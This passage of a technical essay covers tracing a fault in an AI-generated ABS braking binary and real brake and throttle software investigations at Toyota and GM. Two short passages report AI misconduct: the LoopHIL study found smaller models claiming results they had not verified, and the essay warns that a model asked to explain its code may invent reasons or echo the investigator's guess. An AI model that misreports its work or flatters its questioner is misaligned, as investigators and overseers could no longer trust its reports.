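Lockstep detects a flipped bit in one core's register, but it does not detect the fault in the slip routine, because both cores would repeat it. It also misses a bit that was already wrong in shared memory when both cores read it, so the memory needs its own error-correcting codes.

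A stray write from the generated program could also change the monitor's 200-millisecond limit. RISC-V's physical memory protection can prevent this. Trusted software divides memory into ranges, up to 64 on some processors, and sets whether less privileged code may read, write or execute each one. The monitor would run in machine mode, the most privileged mode, and the generated program in user mode, the least privileged. The program could then write to its own variables and to a small area for its requested commands, but not to the monitor's memory or to the addresses that operate the valves. The processor would block a write to either and jump to an error routine in the trusted software.

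Memory protection doesn't stop the program from writing a wrong command to memory it is allowed to change. It also checks only the processor's accesses, so memory needs separate protection from hardware that copies sensor readings into it directly. The generator also has to account for user mode, in which code normally can't block interrupts. The program would have to avoid the pulse-count fault by reading the count again after it reads the time.

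### Braking without the program

Becker and colleagues give six examples of safe states, ranging from loss of traction control to loss of all electronic functions, which leaves only the mechanical brake. The mechanical brake doesn't depend on the program, so it works whichever instruction was wrong, provided that something detects the fault and cuts the current. It doesn't help if a valve is physically stuck, or if the car was braking automatically with the driver's foot off the pedal.

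Most cars also have two hydraulic circuits, so that a leak in one leaves the other working. The second circuit does not protect against a software fault, because the modulator acts on both circuits and one program can release the brakes on all four wheels.

In a car with electric brake actuators and no hydraulic link, cutting the power may remove all braking, so the car needs a second electronic channel. Becker and colleagues require that a failure in the power supply or communication path of one redundant element not affect the other. The second channel also needs a different program, because two copies of the same binary would produce the same error from the same inputs.

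### Dividing an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 allows manufacturers to divide a safety requirement between redundant elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. A requirement rated D, the strictest level, can be split into D and QM (ordinary quality management), C and A, or B and B. If the monitor were rated D, the generated program might need only QM. Most of the reading, testing and proving to the strictest level would then apply to the monitor's 300 instructions instead of the program's 30,000.

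Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself. A sound monitor might satisfy it for loss of braking, but the 200-millisecond rule doesn't prevent locked wheels. The generated program would therefore keep its D rating for that hazard unless the simple controller in a Simplex design were responsible for meeting the requirement.

The elements must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that a fault in one must not disable the other and no single cause may disable both. Memory protection and watchdogs help with the first condition. For the second, engineers have to look for everything the two elements share, including the power supply, the pedal sensor and the requirements document. If one language model wrote both programs, that model is another possible common cause of failure.

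### When one model writes both programs

Like a binary and its reference model, the generated program and the monitor may fail on the same hard inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

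Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed a lack of understanding of geometry, not the specification, so a clearer specification might not have helped.

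Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. After proponents of the method criticised the experiment, they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They admitted 48 programs to the study, written in three programming languages with five agent tools. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing those points. This mistake appeared in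 all three languages.

A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. One very faulty program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. The groups of three that failed at all failed on an average of about 416 inputs, so voting worked well against isolated faults but not against the fault that programs shared.

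Using different models to write the programs helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently when at least two models had written them, and 27 percent when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, which is a concern for braking because a brake monitor matters most in unusual situations.

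Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared models' answers to test questions rather than the programs they wrote, found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. But two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures in code. The two studies measured different things, so they don't settle whether better models would make a monitor more independent.

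These experiments compared programs that did the same job. A monitor has a much smaller job, so its errors may overlap less with those of the braking program. But the same wrong assumption could still make both fail. Suppose a model wrote both for a control loop that runs every millisecond, when the loop actually runs every 10. The monitor's 200-millisecond limit would become 200 cycles, which take two seconds, and any time limit on releases in the braking program would also be ten times too long. At 100 km/h, a two-second release at all four wheels would add 56 metres to the stopping distance.

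Testing can't establish that two programs fail independently when the required failure rates are this low, because showing that they rarely fail together takes as many failure-free hours as showing that one program rarely fails. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted. A manufacturer would have a better case for ASIL decomposition if people wrote the monitor from the hazard analysis, gave it separate sensors where possible, and proved that it enforced its limits even when every command from the generated program was wrong.

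## Tracing a braking failure back to an instruction

Suppose a car with the braking program has no monitor. The driver takes a right-hand hairpin bend with a radius of 10 metres at 20 km/h and brakes after a little over three seconds. The program releases the brakes on both left wheels, which are on the outside of the bend, so the car slows at 2 m/s² instead of 4. It should have stopped after 3.9 metres, but it hits a wall 4.5 metres ahead at 13 km/h.

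The investigators don't know the cause when they start. The fault is in the slip routine with the two wrong bits, which releases the brake on any wheel that turns faster than v_ref, the program's estimate of the car's speed. Normally the program uses the fastest wheel's speed as v_ref, so no wheel can exceed it and the fault has no effect. But to handle faulty sensors, the program uses the mean of the other three wheels as v_ref if one wheel reads more than 10 percent above that mean for 300 cycles, or three seconds. It still calculates the slip of all four wheels. In a long, tight bend, the outer front wheel meets this condition even though its sensor works, so the routine releases its brake.

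### What the car retains

An ECU stores a fault code when one of its checks fails, usually with a snapshot of a few values such as the car's speed. In this car, the fault code is for an implausible speed from the front-left sensor. A mechanic who trusted it would replace a working sensor and leave the program unchanged. Investigators should copy the codes and snapshots before anyone clears them or drives the car, because later faults can overwrite them.

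Nearly every new car in the United States also has an event data recorder, which keeps data from the seconds before a crash. 49 CFR Part 563, a regulation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), specifies what a recorder must store if a manufacturer chooses to install one. The original rules require 5 seconds of data before the crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, a change that was originally set to apply from September 2027.

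Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and backup power to save the data after a crash cut off the battery. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delays the start by a year and phases the rule in. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

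The hairpin crash takes about one second from braking to impact, so investigators would get about two samples under the original rules and about ten under the new ones. Each sample includes the car's speed, the throttle and whether the driver was pressing the brake pedal. These values could show that the driver braked but the car barely slowed, which would rule out the driver pressing the wrong pedal. NHTSA expects the higher sampling rate to help investigators determine whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Manufacturers can choose whether to record ABS activity and steering. If the recording shows that ABS was active during moderate braking on a dry road, investigators have a reason to examine the ABS program.

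The required data does not include individual wheel speeds or brake pressures. In many cars, the recorded vehicle speed comes from the brake controller, so an error in v_ref could affect the record. The recorder saves the data only after an event, such as an airbag deployment or an impact that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If the driver had steered around the wall, the recorder might have saved nothing.

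Some manufacturers collect further data over the mobile network. Even a list of fault codes from other cars could help. If many cars reported an implausible speed at the outer front wheel in tight bends, faulty sensors would be an unlikely explanation.

The ECU's working memory would be the most useful record, because it holds v_ref, the 300-cycle counter and the latest valve commands. It loses its contents when the power goes off. Investigators can read it only if the ECU stayed powered after the crash and the manufacturer can unlock its debug connector.

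### Trap registers

A RISC-V processor records the address of a failed instruction if the failure causes a trap. RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* defines three registers that describe the trap. The mepc register holds the instruction's address, mcause holds a code for the cause, and mtval can hold further details, though some chips always leave it at zero. If memory protection blocks a stray write from the braking program, mepc holds the address of the write instruction, mcause holds 7 (the code for a forbidden write), and mtval may hold the address that the instruction tried to change.

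Interrupts are also traps, so the next pulse from a wheel sensor can overwrite all three registers. The trap routine therefore has to copy them to permanent memory immediately.

In the hairpin, the processor recorded no such error because every instruction was valid and every memory access was allowed. The list of trap causes has no code for an arithmetic error. The RISC-V specification notes that a trap for integer division by zero would have been the only arithmetic trap in the standard instruction set. Floating-point errors only set flags, which the program has to check. This can surprise developers used to other processors. Boichat (2020), in *Trapping integer division by zero*, noted that most of the other processors the team used handle integer division by zero differently.

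The generator could add its own trap to the slip routine. Slip can't exceed 100 percent while a wheel rolls forwards, so a result above 1,024 must be an error. Two more instructions could check for such a result and execute ebreak, which deliberately causes a trap. The address in mepc would then lead investigators directly to the slip routine. The trap routine would also have to restore the driver's brake pressure.

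### Recording the program's path

RISC-V processors can also have a trace encoder, a circuit that records which instructions the processor executes. The two standard trace formats are E-Trace and N-Trace. According to RISC-V International's *Branch Trace*, E-Trace keeps the amount of data small by using about one bit per branch to record whether the program took it. The encoder outputs an address only where the binary doesn't determine the next instruction, for example after an interrupt or a jump to a computed address. A decoder then uses a copy of the binary to fill in the instructions in between.

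The decoder doesn't need source code, which would only add names and line numbers to the result. For a program without source code, keeping the exact binary matters most, because the decoder would reconstruct the wrong path from any other version.

N-Trace uses the same information from the processor but encodes it differently. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, describe an encoder that can produce either format. Their employer, Accemic, sells it. They point out that an instruction that causes an exception never completes, so its address doesn't appear in the trace. Investigators would need mepc as well as the trace to identify that instruction.

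A complete trace takes too much memory for most small ECUs. On processors running Linux, Weiss and Schulz measured between 0.21 and 4.90 bits per instruction, depending on the program. If the braking program executes 30,000 instructions in each 10-millisecond cycle, 20 seconds of trace would take between 1.6 and 37 MB at those rates, compared with 120 kB for the program itself. The encoder also takes up space on the chip. In *Efficient Trace for RISC-V* (2025), an E-Trace system added 9.2 percent to the logic resources of a processor subsystem. These memory and hardware requirements probably explain why engineers use traces mainly during development and production cars seldom store them.

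A branch trace also contains no speeds or pressures. In the hairpin, it would show that the slip routine jumped to the release code, but not whether the wheel was really slipping.

Recording only the program's inputs would take less memory, and an emulator can recompute every instruction and register from them. If the sensor readings take 32 bytes per cycle, 20 seconds of them take 64 kB. To reproduce timing faults such as the one with the pulse count, the record must also include when each interrupt arrived, which can be measured with RISC-V's minstret register, a counter of completed instructions. At 100 km/h and four bytes per interrupt, four wheel sensors would add about 213 kB. The record must also include a copy of the program's variables from the start of the 20 seconds.

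### Reproducing the failure

Before replaying anything, engineers have to confirm which program the car was running. They read the binary and the calibration data from its ECU, hash each, and compare the hashes with the manufacturer's records. Matching hashes show that the program memory is intact. This matters here because each of the two wrong instructions differs from the correct one by a single bit, which damaged memory could in principle have caused.

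If the car stored no wheel speeds, engineers can estimate them from the recorded speed and steering angle. Let R be the radius of the path of the rear axle's midpoint, w the distance between the left and right wheels, and L the distance between the axles. The rear wheels follow circles of radius R ± w/2, and the front wheels follow circles of radius

√((R ± w/2)² + L²)

The plus sign applies to the outer wheels. Each wheel's speed is proportional to its radius. With R = 10 metres, w = 1.5 metres and L = 2.7 metres, a car at 20 km/h has these wheel speeds:

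| Wheel | Speed | Slip relative to a v_ref of 19.76 km/h | Valve command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | 22.17 km/h | −12 percent | Release |
| Rear left | 21.50 km/h | −9 percent | Release |
| Front right | 19.27 km/h | 2 percent | Pressure unchanged |
| Rear right | 18.50 km/h | 6 percent | Pressure unchanged |

The front-left wheel turns 12 percent faster than the mean of the other three, so after three seconds the program uses the mean of those three, 19.76 km/h, as v_ref. The engineers can reproduce the release without knowing this rule. They feed the four wheel speeds and the brake signal to a second ECU on a test bench, and it releases the left brakes. Because their estimate of the bend's radius is uncertain, they repeat the test with other radii. The release occurs only in bends with a radius under about 12 metres.

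A bench test with four equal, constant speeds would not have revealed the fault. *EmbedGym* (2026) warns that tests of embedded programs by AI agents can likewise miss faults that depend on the input if the board's sensor readings stay constant and no one presses its buttons.

Engineers can then shorten the failing input by delta debugging, a method that Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999. Software divides the input into pieces and tests it with some of them left out. If the failure still occurs, the software continues with the shorter input. Otherwise, it puts the pieces back and tries leaving out others, then divides the input into smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

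The software can replace parts of the recording with steady straight-line driving at 20 km/h. Deleting cycles instead would make the wheel speeds jump, which might trigger other checks. Twenty seconds of driving contain 2,000 cycles, which an emulator running 33 times faster than real time replays in 0.6 seconds. A few hundred attempts therefore take a few minutes.

The failure requires only 300 cycles with three wheels at 20.00 km/h and the front-left wheel at 22.01 km/h, with the driver braking in the last cycle. With 299 cycles, or with the front-left wheel at 22.00 km/h, the program leaves the pressure unchanged. The engineers now know to look for a time limit of three seconds and a limit of 10 percent on the difference between wheel speeds. They also know that the steering angle makes no difference.

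### Finding the responsible instructions

The emulator can run the 22.00 and 22.01 km/h cases and list the addresses that each executes. The two lists first differ at a branch in the sensor rule, because the wheel speed exceeds the 10 percent limit only in the 22.01 km/h case. This comparison identifies the condition that exposes the fault, but the wrong instructions are in a different routine.

Comparing many runs can mislead engineers in the same way. A common method gives each block of instructions a score of

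f / √(F × (f + p))

where F is the number of failing runs, f the number of failing runs that executed the block, and p the number of passing runs that did. Suppose engineers replay 1,000 recorded stops and 50 fail. The block that discards a wheel's reading runs in all 50, and also in 10 passing runs in which the driver braked only after the bend. Its score is 50 / √(50 × 60), or 0.91. The slip routine runs in all 1,000 stops, so it scores only 0.22. The faulty routine is near the bottom of the ranking because the program uses it all the time.

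Slicing is more useful here. Mark Weiser introduced this method around 1980 to find the parts of a program that can affect a chosen value. Engineers start from the wrong valve command and work backwards, keeping only the instructions that contributed to it. In the shortest failing case, the emulator gives the actual value at each step:

| Step backwards | Value |
|---|---|
| The branch compares the slip with the limit of 205 | 2,147,380, so the program releases the pressure |
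| The division produces the slip | 4,294,761,472 / 2,000 |
| The shift multiplies the speed difference by 1,024 | −205,824, which the division reads as 4,294,761,472 |
| The subtraction produces the speed difference | 2,000 − 2,201 = −201 |
| The sensor rule sets v_ref | 2,000, the mean of the other three wheels |

The speeds are in hundredths of a km/h. The negative difference is correct for a wheel that turns faster than the estimate, so the calculation goes wrong at the division.

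An engineer can confirm this in the emulator by correcting both the division and the branch, since correcting only one doesn't stop the release.

A tool can also slice the binary without running it, but it has to allow for every possible input. If it can't determine where an instruction writes, it has to assume that the instruction might have changed v_ref, and the slice can grow to much of the program.

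Most of these steps work without source code, but the results take longer to interpret:

| Step | With source code and debug information | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce and shorten the failure | The shortest failing input | The same input |
| Compare a passing and a failing run | The line of C that compares the fastest wheel with the others | The address of a branch that compares two unnamed values |
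| Slice back from the valve command | A line of C that calculates slip with unsigned variables | Five instructions, whose registers and units the engineer has to identify |
| Compare with the previous version | The changed lines, with their author and reason | Changed bytes, which help only if most of the program stayed the same |

### Comparing versions after regeneration

If the previous version of the program braked correctly in the hairpin, the cause must be something that changed. Zeller first used delta debugging to find such a change. A new version of a debugging program had 178,000 changed lines, and he narrowed the cause of a failure to one of them by building and testing versions with only some of the changes.

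This doesn't work if a generator has rewritten the whole binary. The old program might have kept v_ref in memory and calculated slip in thousandths, while the new one keeps v_ref in a register and calculates slip in units of 1/1,024. Nearly every byte can differ, so the list of changes can be almost as long as the program. Engineers also can't combine half of each version, because jumps in the old half would go to the wrong addresses in the new half.

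Engineers could still exchange whole functions between the old and new programs if the generator kept the same functions in both, with the same inputs, outputs and addresses for stored variables. With 300 functions of about 100 instructions each, they could put half of the new functions into the old program, test it, and repeat with whichever half contains the fault. If a single function causes the failure, nine tests are enough to find it.

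Otherwise, engineers can run both versions on the hairpin data and look for the first cycle in which the valve commands differ. With a list of state variables, they can also compare v_ref and the counter in each version. If the old version had no sensor rule, v_ref would drop after three seconds in the new version but stay the same in the old one.

### How well AI agents find faults

AI agents now find small faults in source code very reliably. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues put 610 faults into short Python programs, each by changing one expression on one line (*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, 2026). The agents received the program and a precise description of its task, but no tests. Three agents located between 98.2 and 99.9 percent of the faults without running the programs.

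Daxerer and colleagues then rewrote the programs without changing what they did. Renaming the variables to single letters barely affected accuracy, which is encouraging for a binary without variable names. Restructuring loops and conditions reduced it more, by up to 3.8 percentage points. Accuracy on the rewritten programs ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. When told to use a debugger, the two less accurate agents made about 60 percent fewer errors on these programs, but the instruction multiplied token use by 14.7 to 27. When the debugger was optional, the agents tended to run the program on inputs they chose and seldom stepped through it.

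The braking program is a much harder case than the original Python solutions, which typically had between 8 and 19 lines, depending on difficulty. For each Python fault, correcting one line made every test pass, whereas the slip routine needs two corrections.

Accuracy is lower in large codebases. The system in *RepoRepair* (2026) first looks for the faulty file and then for the faulty function. In one set of 517 problems, it found the right files for 309 and the right functions for 273 of those, or 53 percent of the total.

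Knowing where a fault is doesn't necessarily help an agent repair it. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) analysed 16,248 repair attempts in Python and Java. They gave three models suggestions from six fault-location methods and compared the results with unaided attempts. The success rate fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. Accurate locations reduced the tokens used for repair by up to 39.2 percent. Describing the cause could raise the success rate above that achieved with the location alone. In the hairpin case, "a negative number reaches an unsigned division" would probably help an agent more than the address of the branch.

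Access to hardware can help too. In *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026), agents that could control and measure wireless devices completed 79 percent of their tasks, compared with 54 percent without hardware. The smaller models often reported results they had not verified, so the researchers still consider independent hardware checks necessary.

These experiments used source code or wireless hardware, so they provide little evidence about finding a fault in a brake binary. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) does test agents on binaries, without telling them where to start or what kind of fault to expect. A language model then checks each explanation against evidence from a software crash. The slip fault doesn't crash the program, so an agent's explanation would need a different check, such as replaying the hairpin data.

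### Deciding the cause

After finding the instructions involved in a braking failure, investigators still need to determine its cause. It could be a hardware fault, a sensor fault, a generator error or a wrong specification, and each needs a different remedy.

Hardware is unlikely to be the cause, because the hashes match and the same brake release occurs on a second ECU and in the emulator. If the failure had occurred only on the original ECU, engineers would suspect its processor, memory or wiring. If it had never occurred again, they couldn't exclude a brief hardware fault or a badly timed interrupt.

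To check the front-left sensor, engineers can turn the wheel at a known speed and count the pulses. In this car, the count is right, so the wheel really was turning faster than the others and the fault code was wrong.

To distinguish a generator error from a wrong specification, engineers compare the program with its requirements. Suppose one requirement allows a release only when slip is at least 20 percent. Then the generator made an error, because the program released two wheels with negative slip. If the requirements had not covered wheels that turn faster than v_ref, the specification would have been at fault. With source code, engineers could also check whether the compiler was responsible. If the C code used signed numbers and the binary contained an unsigned division, the compiler would have introduced the fault.

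The program follows the sensor rule exactly, but the rule itself is wrong because whoever wrote it overlooked tight bends. The crash therefore had two causes, and correcting only one would leave a danger. If engineers corrected only the sensor rule, a sensor that really did read too high could still make the program release that wheel's brake. If they corrected only the slip routine, v_ref would still be too low in the hairpin. Suppose the rear-left wheel slowed from 21.50 to 17.20 km/h, a true slip of 20 percent. The mean of the three wheels would fall to 18.32 km/h, and the program would calculate a slip of only 6 percent, so ABS would not act and the wheel could lock.

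Investigators may also ask the language model why it used an unsigned division, but the answer is weak evidence. The model has no record of the calculation that produced each instruction, so it generates a likely reason from the code, as any other model could. It may also agree with whatever cause the investigator suggests. Even reasoning text saved when the model wrote the program may omit what determined the result. Engineers can still use the answer as a hypothesis. If it identifies the unsigned instructions as the cause, they can correct both in the emulator and check whether the release still occurs.

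### Patching or regenerating

Fixing the slip routine means changing only two bits. The corrected instructions are the same length as the old ones, so nothing else in the program moves, and engineers can compare the two binaries to confirm that no other bit changed. ISO 26262 requires them to analyse what a change could affect before they make it. For this fix, they would prove the routine's postcondition again, recalculate the running time because a signed division can take longer, and repeat the full set of tests on the ECU. They would also replay the recorded stops and drive the hairpin. Proofs about other routines remain valid if they depend only on properties that the corrected routine still has.

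Patching the binary also leaves the specification unchanged, so the unsigned division could return if the manufacturer later generated a new version from it. Engineers should therefore add a requirement to the specification that the program never release the brake on a wheel that turns faster than v_ref.

The sensor rule is harder to patch. At full steering lock, with a radius of about 4 metres, the outer front wheel of this car turns 34 percent faster than the mean of the others. Raising the limit from 10 to 35 percent would change only a constant, but the program would then accept a sensor that reads a third too high. A better rule would calculate each wheel's expected speed from the steering angle, but this needs more instructions than the old code has room for. Engineers could put them at the end of the program and add a jump to them, but they would have to verify the new code, and repeated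 patches would make the binary harder to follow.

If engineers instead correct the specification and regenerate the program, they have to repeat the tests, proofs and analyses for the whole binary, and any 300-hour reading of it. The failing hairpin case becomes a new test, and the hidden tests should include bends with other radii and directions, taken at other speeds.

The manufacturer could reduce this work by regenerating only the sensor rule and keeping every other function at its old address. Engineers could then confirm with a byte comparison that the rest of the program had not changed. They would still have to check every function that uses v_ref, because the new rule would change its values. For cars already on the road, the manufacturer could install the two-bit patch first, since it stops the wrongful release, and add the new sensor rule once engineers had verified it.

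### What to store when the program is generated

An investigation like this one depends on records that the manufacturer has to create before the car is sold. For each version of the program, it should keep:

- the exact binary and calibration data, with a hash of each and a list of the cars that received them
- the specification and the provenance record of how the generator produced the binary
- the start and end of every function, its inputs and outputs, and the registers it uses
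- the list of state variables
- the requirement tags, with the results of the checks on them
- the tests, the expected results and the addresses that each test executed, so that engineers have passing runs to compare with a failure
- the emulator, the models of the sensors and valves, and the reference model, in versions that still run together
- the proofs and the tools that check them, so that engineers can repeat them after a patch
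- the previous version of the program, with all the same records
- the format of the data that the car saves after a failure, including individual wheel speeds, brake commands, interrupt times and the contents of the trap registers

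## How real brake and throttle software failures were investigated

Investigators of real failures often start with a complaint and a car that now works normally, whereas the engineers in the hairpin example could reproduce the brake failure at will. Nobody has reported that a language model wrote any of the software in the cases below, and the software's makers could presumably read the source code. Even so, GM had to repair one fault twice, and experts still disagree about Toyota's throttle software.

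### NASA's search for an electronic cause at Toyota

Around 2009, a growing number of American drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the US because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some accounts seemed to fit neither explanation, and some people suspected the electronic throttle. This system uses a computer instead of a cable to connect the pedal to the engine. The computer reads two sensors in the pedal and controls how far a motor opens the throttle, so a software error could in principle open the throttle without the driver pressing the pedal.

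Congress asked for a study, and NHTSA called in NASA. Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* reports that 30 NASA engineers spent ten months on it and examined more than 280,000 lines of software, at least 45 times the braking program's estimated length in C. At 100 to 200 lines an hour, one reading would take 1,400 to 2,800 hours, or less than three weeks for 30 people, so reading was a small part of the job. Most of the difficulty was in working out how pieces of code, sensors and wiring might interact.

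NASA's engineers ran three static analysis tools on the source code. They also modeled parts of the software and had a program search through possible orders of events, as they explain in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*. To keep track of the possible causes, they drew a fishbone diagram, which starts from the failure and branches into hardware and software faults that might produce it. They then had to reach a conclusion about each possible fault.

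Other engineers took apart components of the cars and exposed whole vehicles to strong electromagnetic fields. They found one electronic way to open the throttle wide, which required two separate faults in the pedal's sensor circuits, each within a narrow range of electrical resistance. In one failed pedal, a thin crystal of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a fault of this kind. But the first fault would normally leave a fault code, and warranty records contained fewer codes than the engineers would expect if such faults explained the complaints.

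NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reported no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had described. Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department is NHTSA's parent body, made a stronger claim when he announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The engineers had been more careful, writing that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that a lack of proof against the throttle system did not vindicate it.

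NHTSA also found evidence against a software cause when it inspected 58 cars after crashes that drivers blamed on sudden acceleration. In most of the cars, the event data recorder showed no braking or only late braking, and the agency concluded that most of these drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

Outsiders could not easily check any of this, because Toyota's code was confidential. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that criticised both agencies, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the agencies had reached their conclusions. Toyota also hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. In a draft status report, Exponent (2010) listed a review of the design and specification, then a source code review, static analysis, simulations and a check of the validation reports. Its engineers therefore had documents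 describing what the software was supposed to do, as well as the code.

### The task that could die

A lawsuit gave a second group of engineers access to the code. In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her 2005 Camry as she left a highway in Oklahoma. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded systems engineer, was the plaintiffs' software expert in *Bookout v. Toyota*. He led a team of seven who read Toyota's source code in a guarded room in Maryland with no internet connection. His report ran to more than 750 pages.

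According to Barr, his team saw code that NASA had not reviewed. The throttle computer had a main processor and a monitor chip, each with its own software, according to slides by Koopman (2014), a Carnegie Mellon researcher who also testified for the plaintiffs. NASA had studied the main processor's software, while Barr's team read the software for both.

The main processor's operating system ran about two dozen tasks, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. One of them, which Barr called Task X in public because its real name was confidential, calculated how far the throttle should open. Barr's theory is that a change to a single bit in the table where the operating system records which tasks to run could stop Task X from ever running again, while the other tasks and the engine kept going. The code that moves the throttle would then keep using the last opening that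 Task X calculated, so the throttle would no longer follow the pedal.

Several protections should have detected the failure, but Barr found a gap in each. Task X contained many of the fail-safe checks and much of the code that stored fault codes, so these stopped when it did. A hardware timer interrupt restarted the watchdog, and kept doing so after the task had died. The monitor chip could detect a conflict between the throttle and the brake pedal, but only when the driver's use of the brake changed. A driver who was already braking when the task died might have had to lift off the pedal completely before the chip would act, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

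Barr said that software bugs, random hardware errors or a stack overflow might change the bit. Toyota had estimated that the stack never filled more than 41 percent of its space. Barr's team calculated 94 percent, without counting functions that called themselves, whose memory use has no obvious limit. If the stack overflowed, it would overwrite the operating system's data, which lay next to it in memory. The program also had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the code can change, so anyone tracing what could alter one value had to search very widely.

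The plaintiffs' experts tested part of this theory on real Camrys. They deliberately changed the bit so that the task died while the car was running, and the driver lost control of the throttle. This method, called fault injection, showed convincingly what happens after the task dies, but not how often the bit changes by itself. Nobody demonstrated that it had changed in Bookout's car. The task's death stored no fault code, and switching off the ignition would have erased the evidence from memory. In Barr's opinion, a software failure was more likely than not. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while the plaintiffs pointed to long skid marks as a sign that she had braked.

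In October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

NASA and Barr don't directly contradict each other. NASA looked for a fault that would account for the complaints and could not demonstrate one. Barr described a fault that could happen and would leave little trace, a kind of possibility NASA had declined to rule out. They disagree about how likely it was, which depends heavily on whether the main processor's memory used error-correcting codes, which would repair a single changed bit. NASA had understood that it did, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had no such protection. If he was right, NASA underestimated a risk because it had wrong information about the chip, even though it had the complete source code of the main program.

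The recorder data still favours Toyota, since task death seems a poor explanation for dozens of cars in which the driver apparently never braked. The surviving evidence does not establish what caused Bookout's own crash. If the car had saved its list of running tasks after the crash, that list could have established the cause, and it would have taken up a few bytes of permanent memory.

### GM's brake release and its two repairs

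In October 2026, GM recalled 67,380 electric vehicles in the US because an error in a slip calculation could release the brakes in a slow, sharp turn, much as in the hairpin example. GM had recalled some of the same cars for a similar fault two years earlier.

The first recall covered 21,469 all-wheel-drive Cadillac Lyriqs. The details come from GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-589* (2024), the form on which a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect. For the second, press accounts of the filing supply the dates:

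| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2023 | GM learns of a complaint that may be related, without a crash |
| 15 February and 12 March 2024 | GM receives two reports of minor crashes after an alleged loss of braking |
| 31 May 2024 | GM opens an investigation, after engineering analysis and tests |
| 1 August 2024 | GM decides on the first recall |
| 10 April 2026 | A GM technical expert reports a 2024 Lyriq that hit a garage at low speed |
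| Late October 2026 | GM decides on the second recall |
| 29 October 2026 | GM files the second recall with NHTSA |

In 2024, engineers took 168 days to get from the first crash report to the recall decision, and 106 of those days passed before the formal investigation began. They retrieved data from other cars but identified no further cases. They found that the failure could occur only if ABS activated on a dry road at less than 25 mph (40 km/h) when the wheels weren't really slipping. If the wheels then moved in a particular sequence, the program kept commanding a release of brake pressure, and the brakes could become weak or stop working. GM did not say on the recall form whether drivers would get any warning.

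GM's remedy was a software update, which its release notes described as a correction to false detection of wheel slip. GM's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2026) lists 21,304 of the 21,469 cars, or 99.2 percent, as repaired by the middle of 2026, so a low repair rate can't explain why the problem returned. AutoSpies' *SPIES PULL A NOSTRADAMUS* (2026) reports that the earlier update had not fully resolved the condition.

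The second investigation began after a car hit a garage, an accident that is easy to blame on the driver. Abraham reports in *GM Recalls 67,380 EVs Including The Cadillac Lyriq And Chevy Blazer EV* that the expert raised it through an internal safety programme called Speak Up for Safety. GM found 24 complaints, including 20 that involved minor crashes and two that claimed minor injuries. The oldest dated from 24 February 2024, before the first recall. Some evidence of the second fault may therefore have existed while engineers were still working on the first, although a complaint that old could also describe the first fault.

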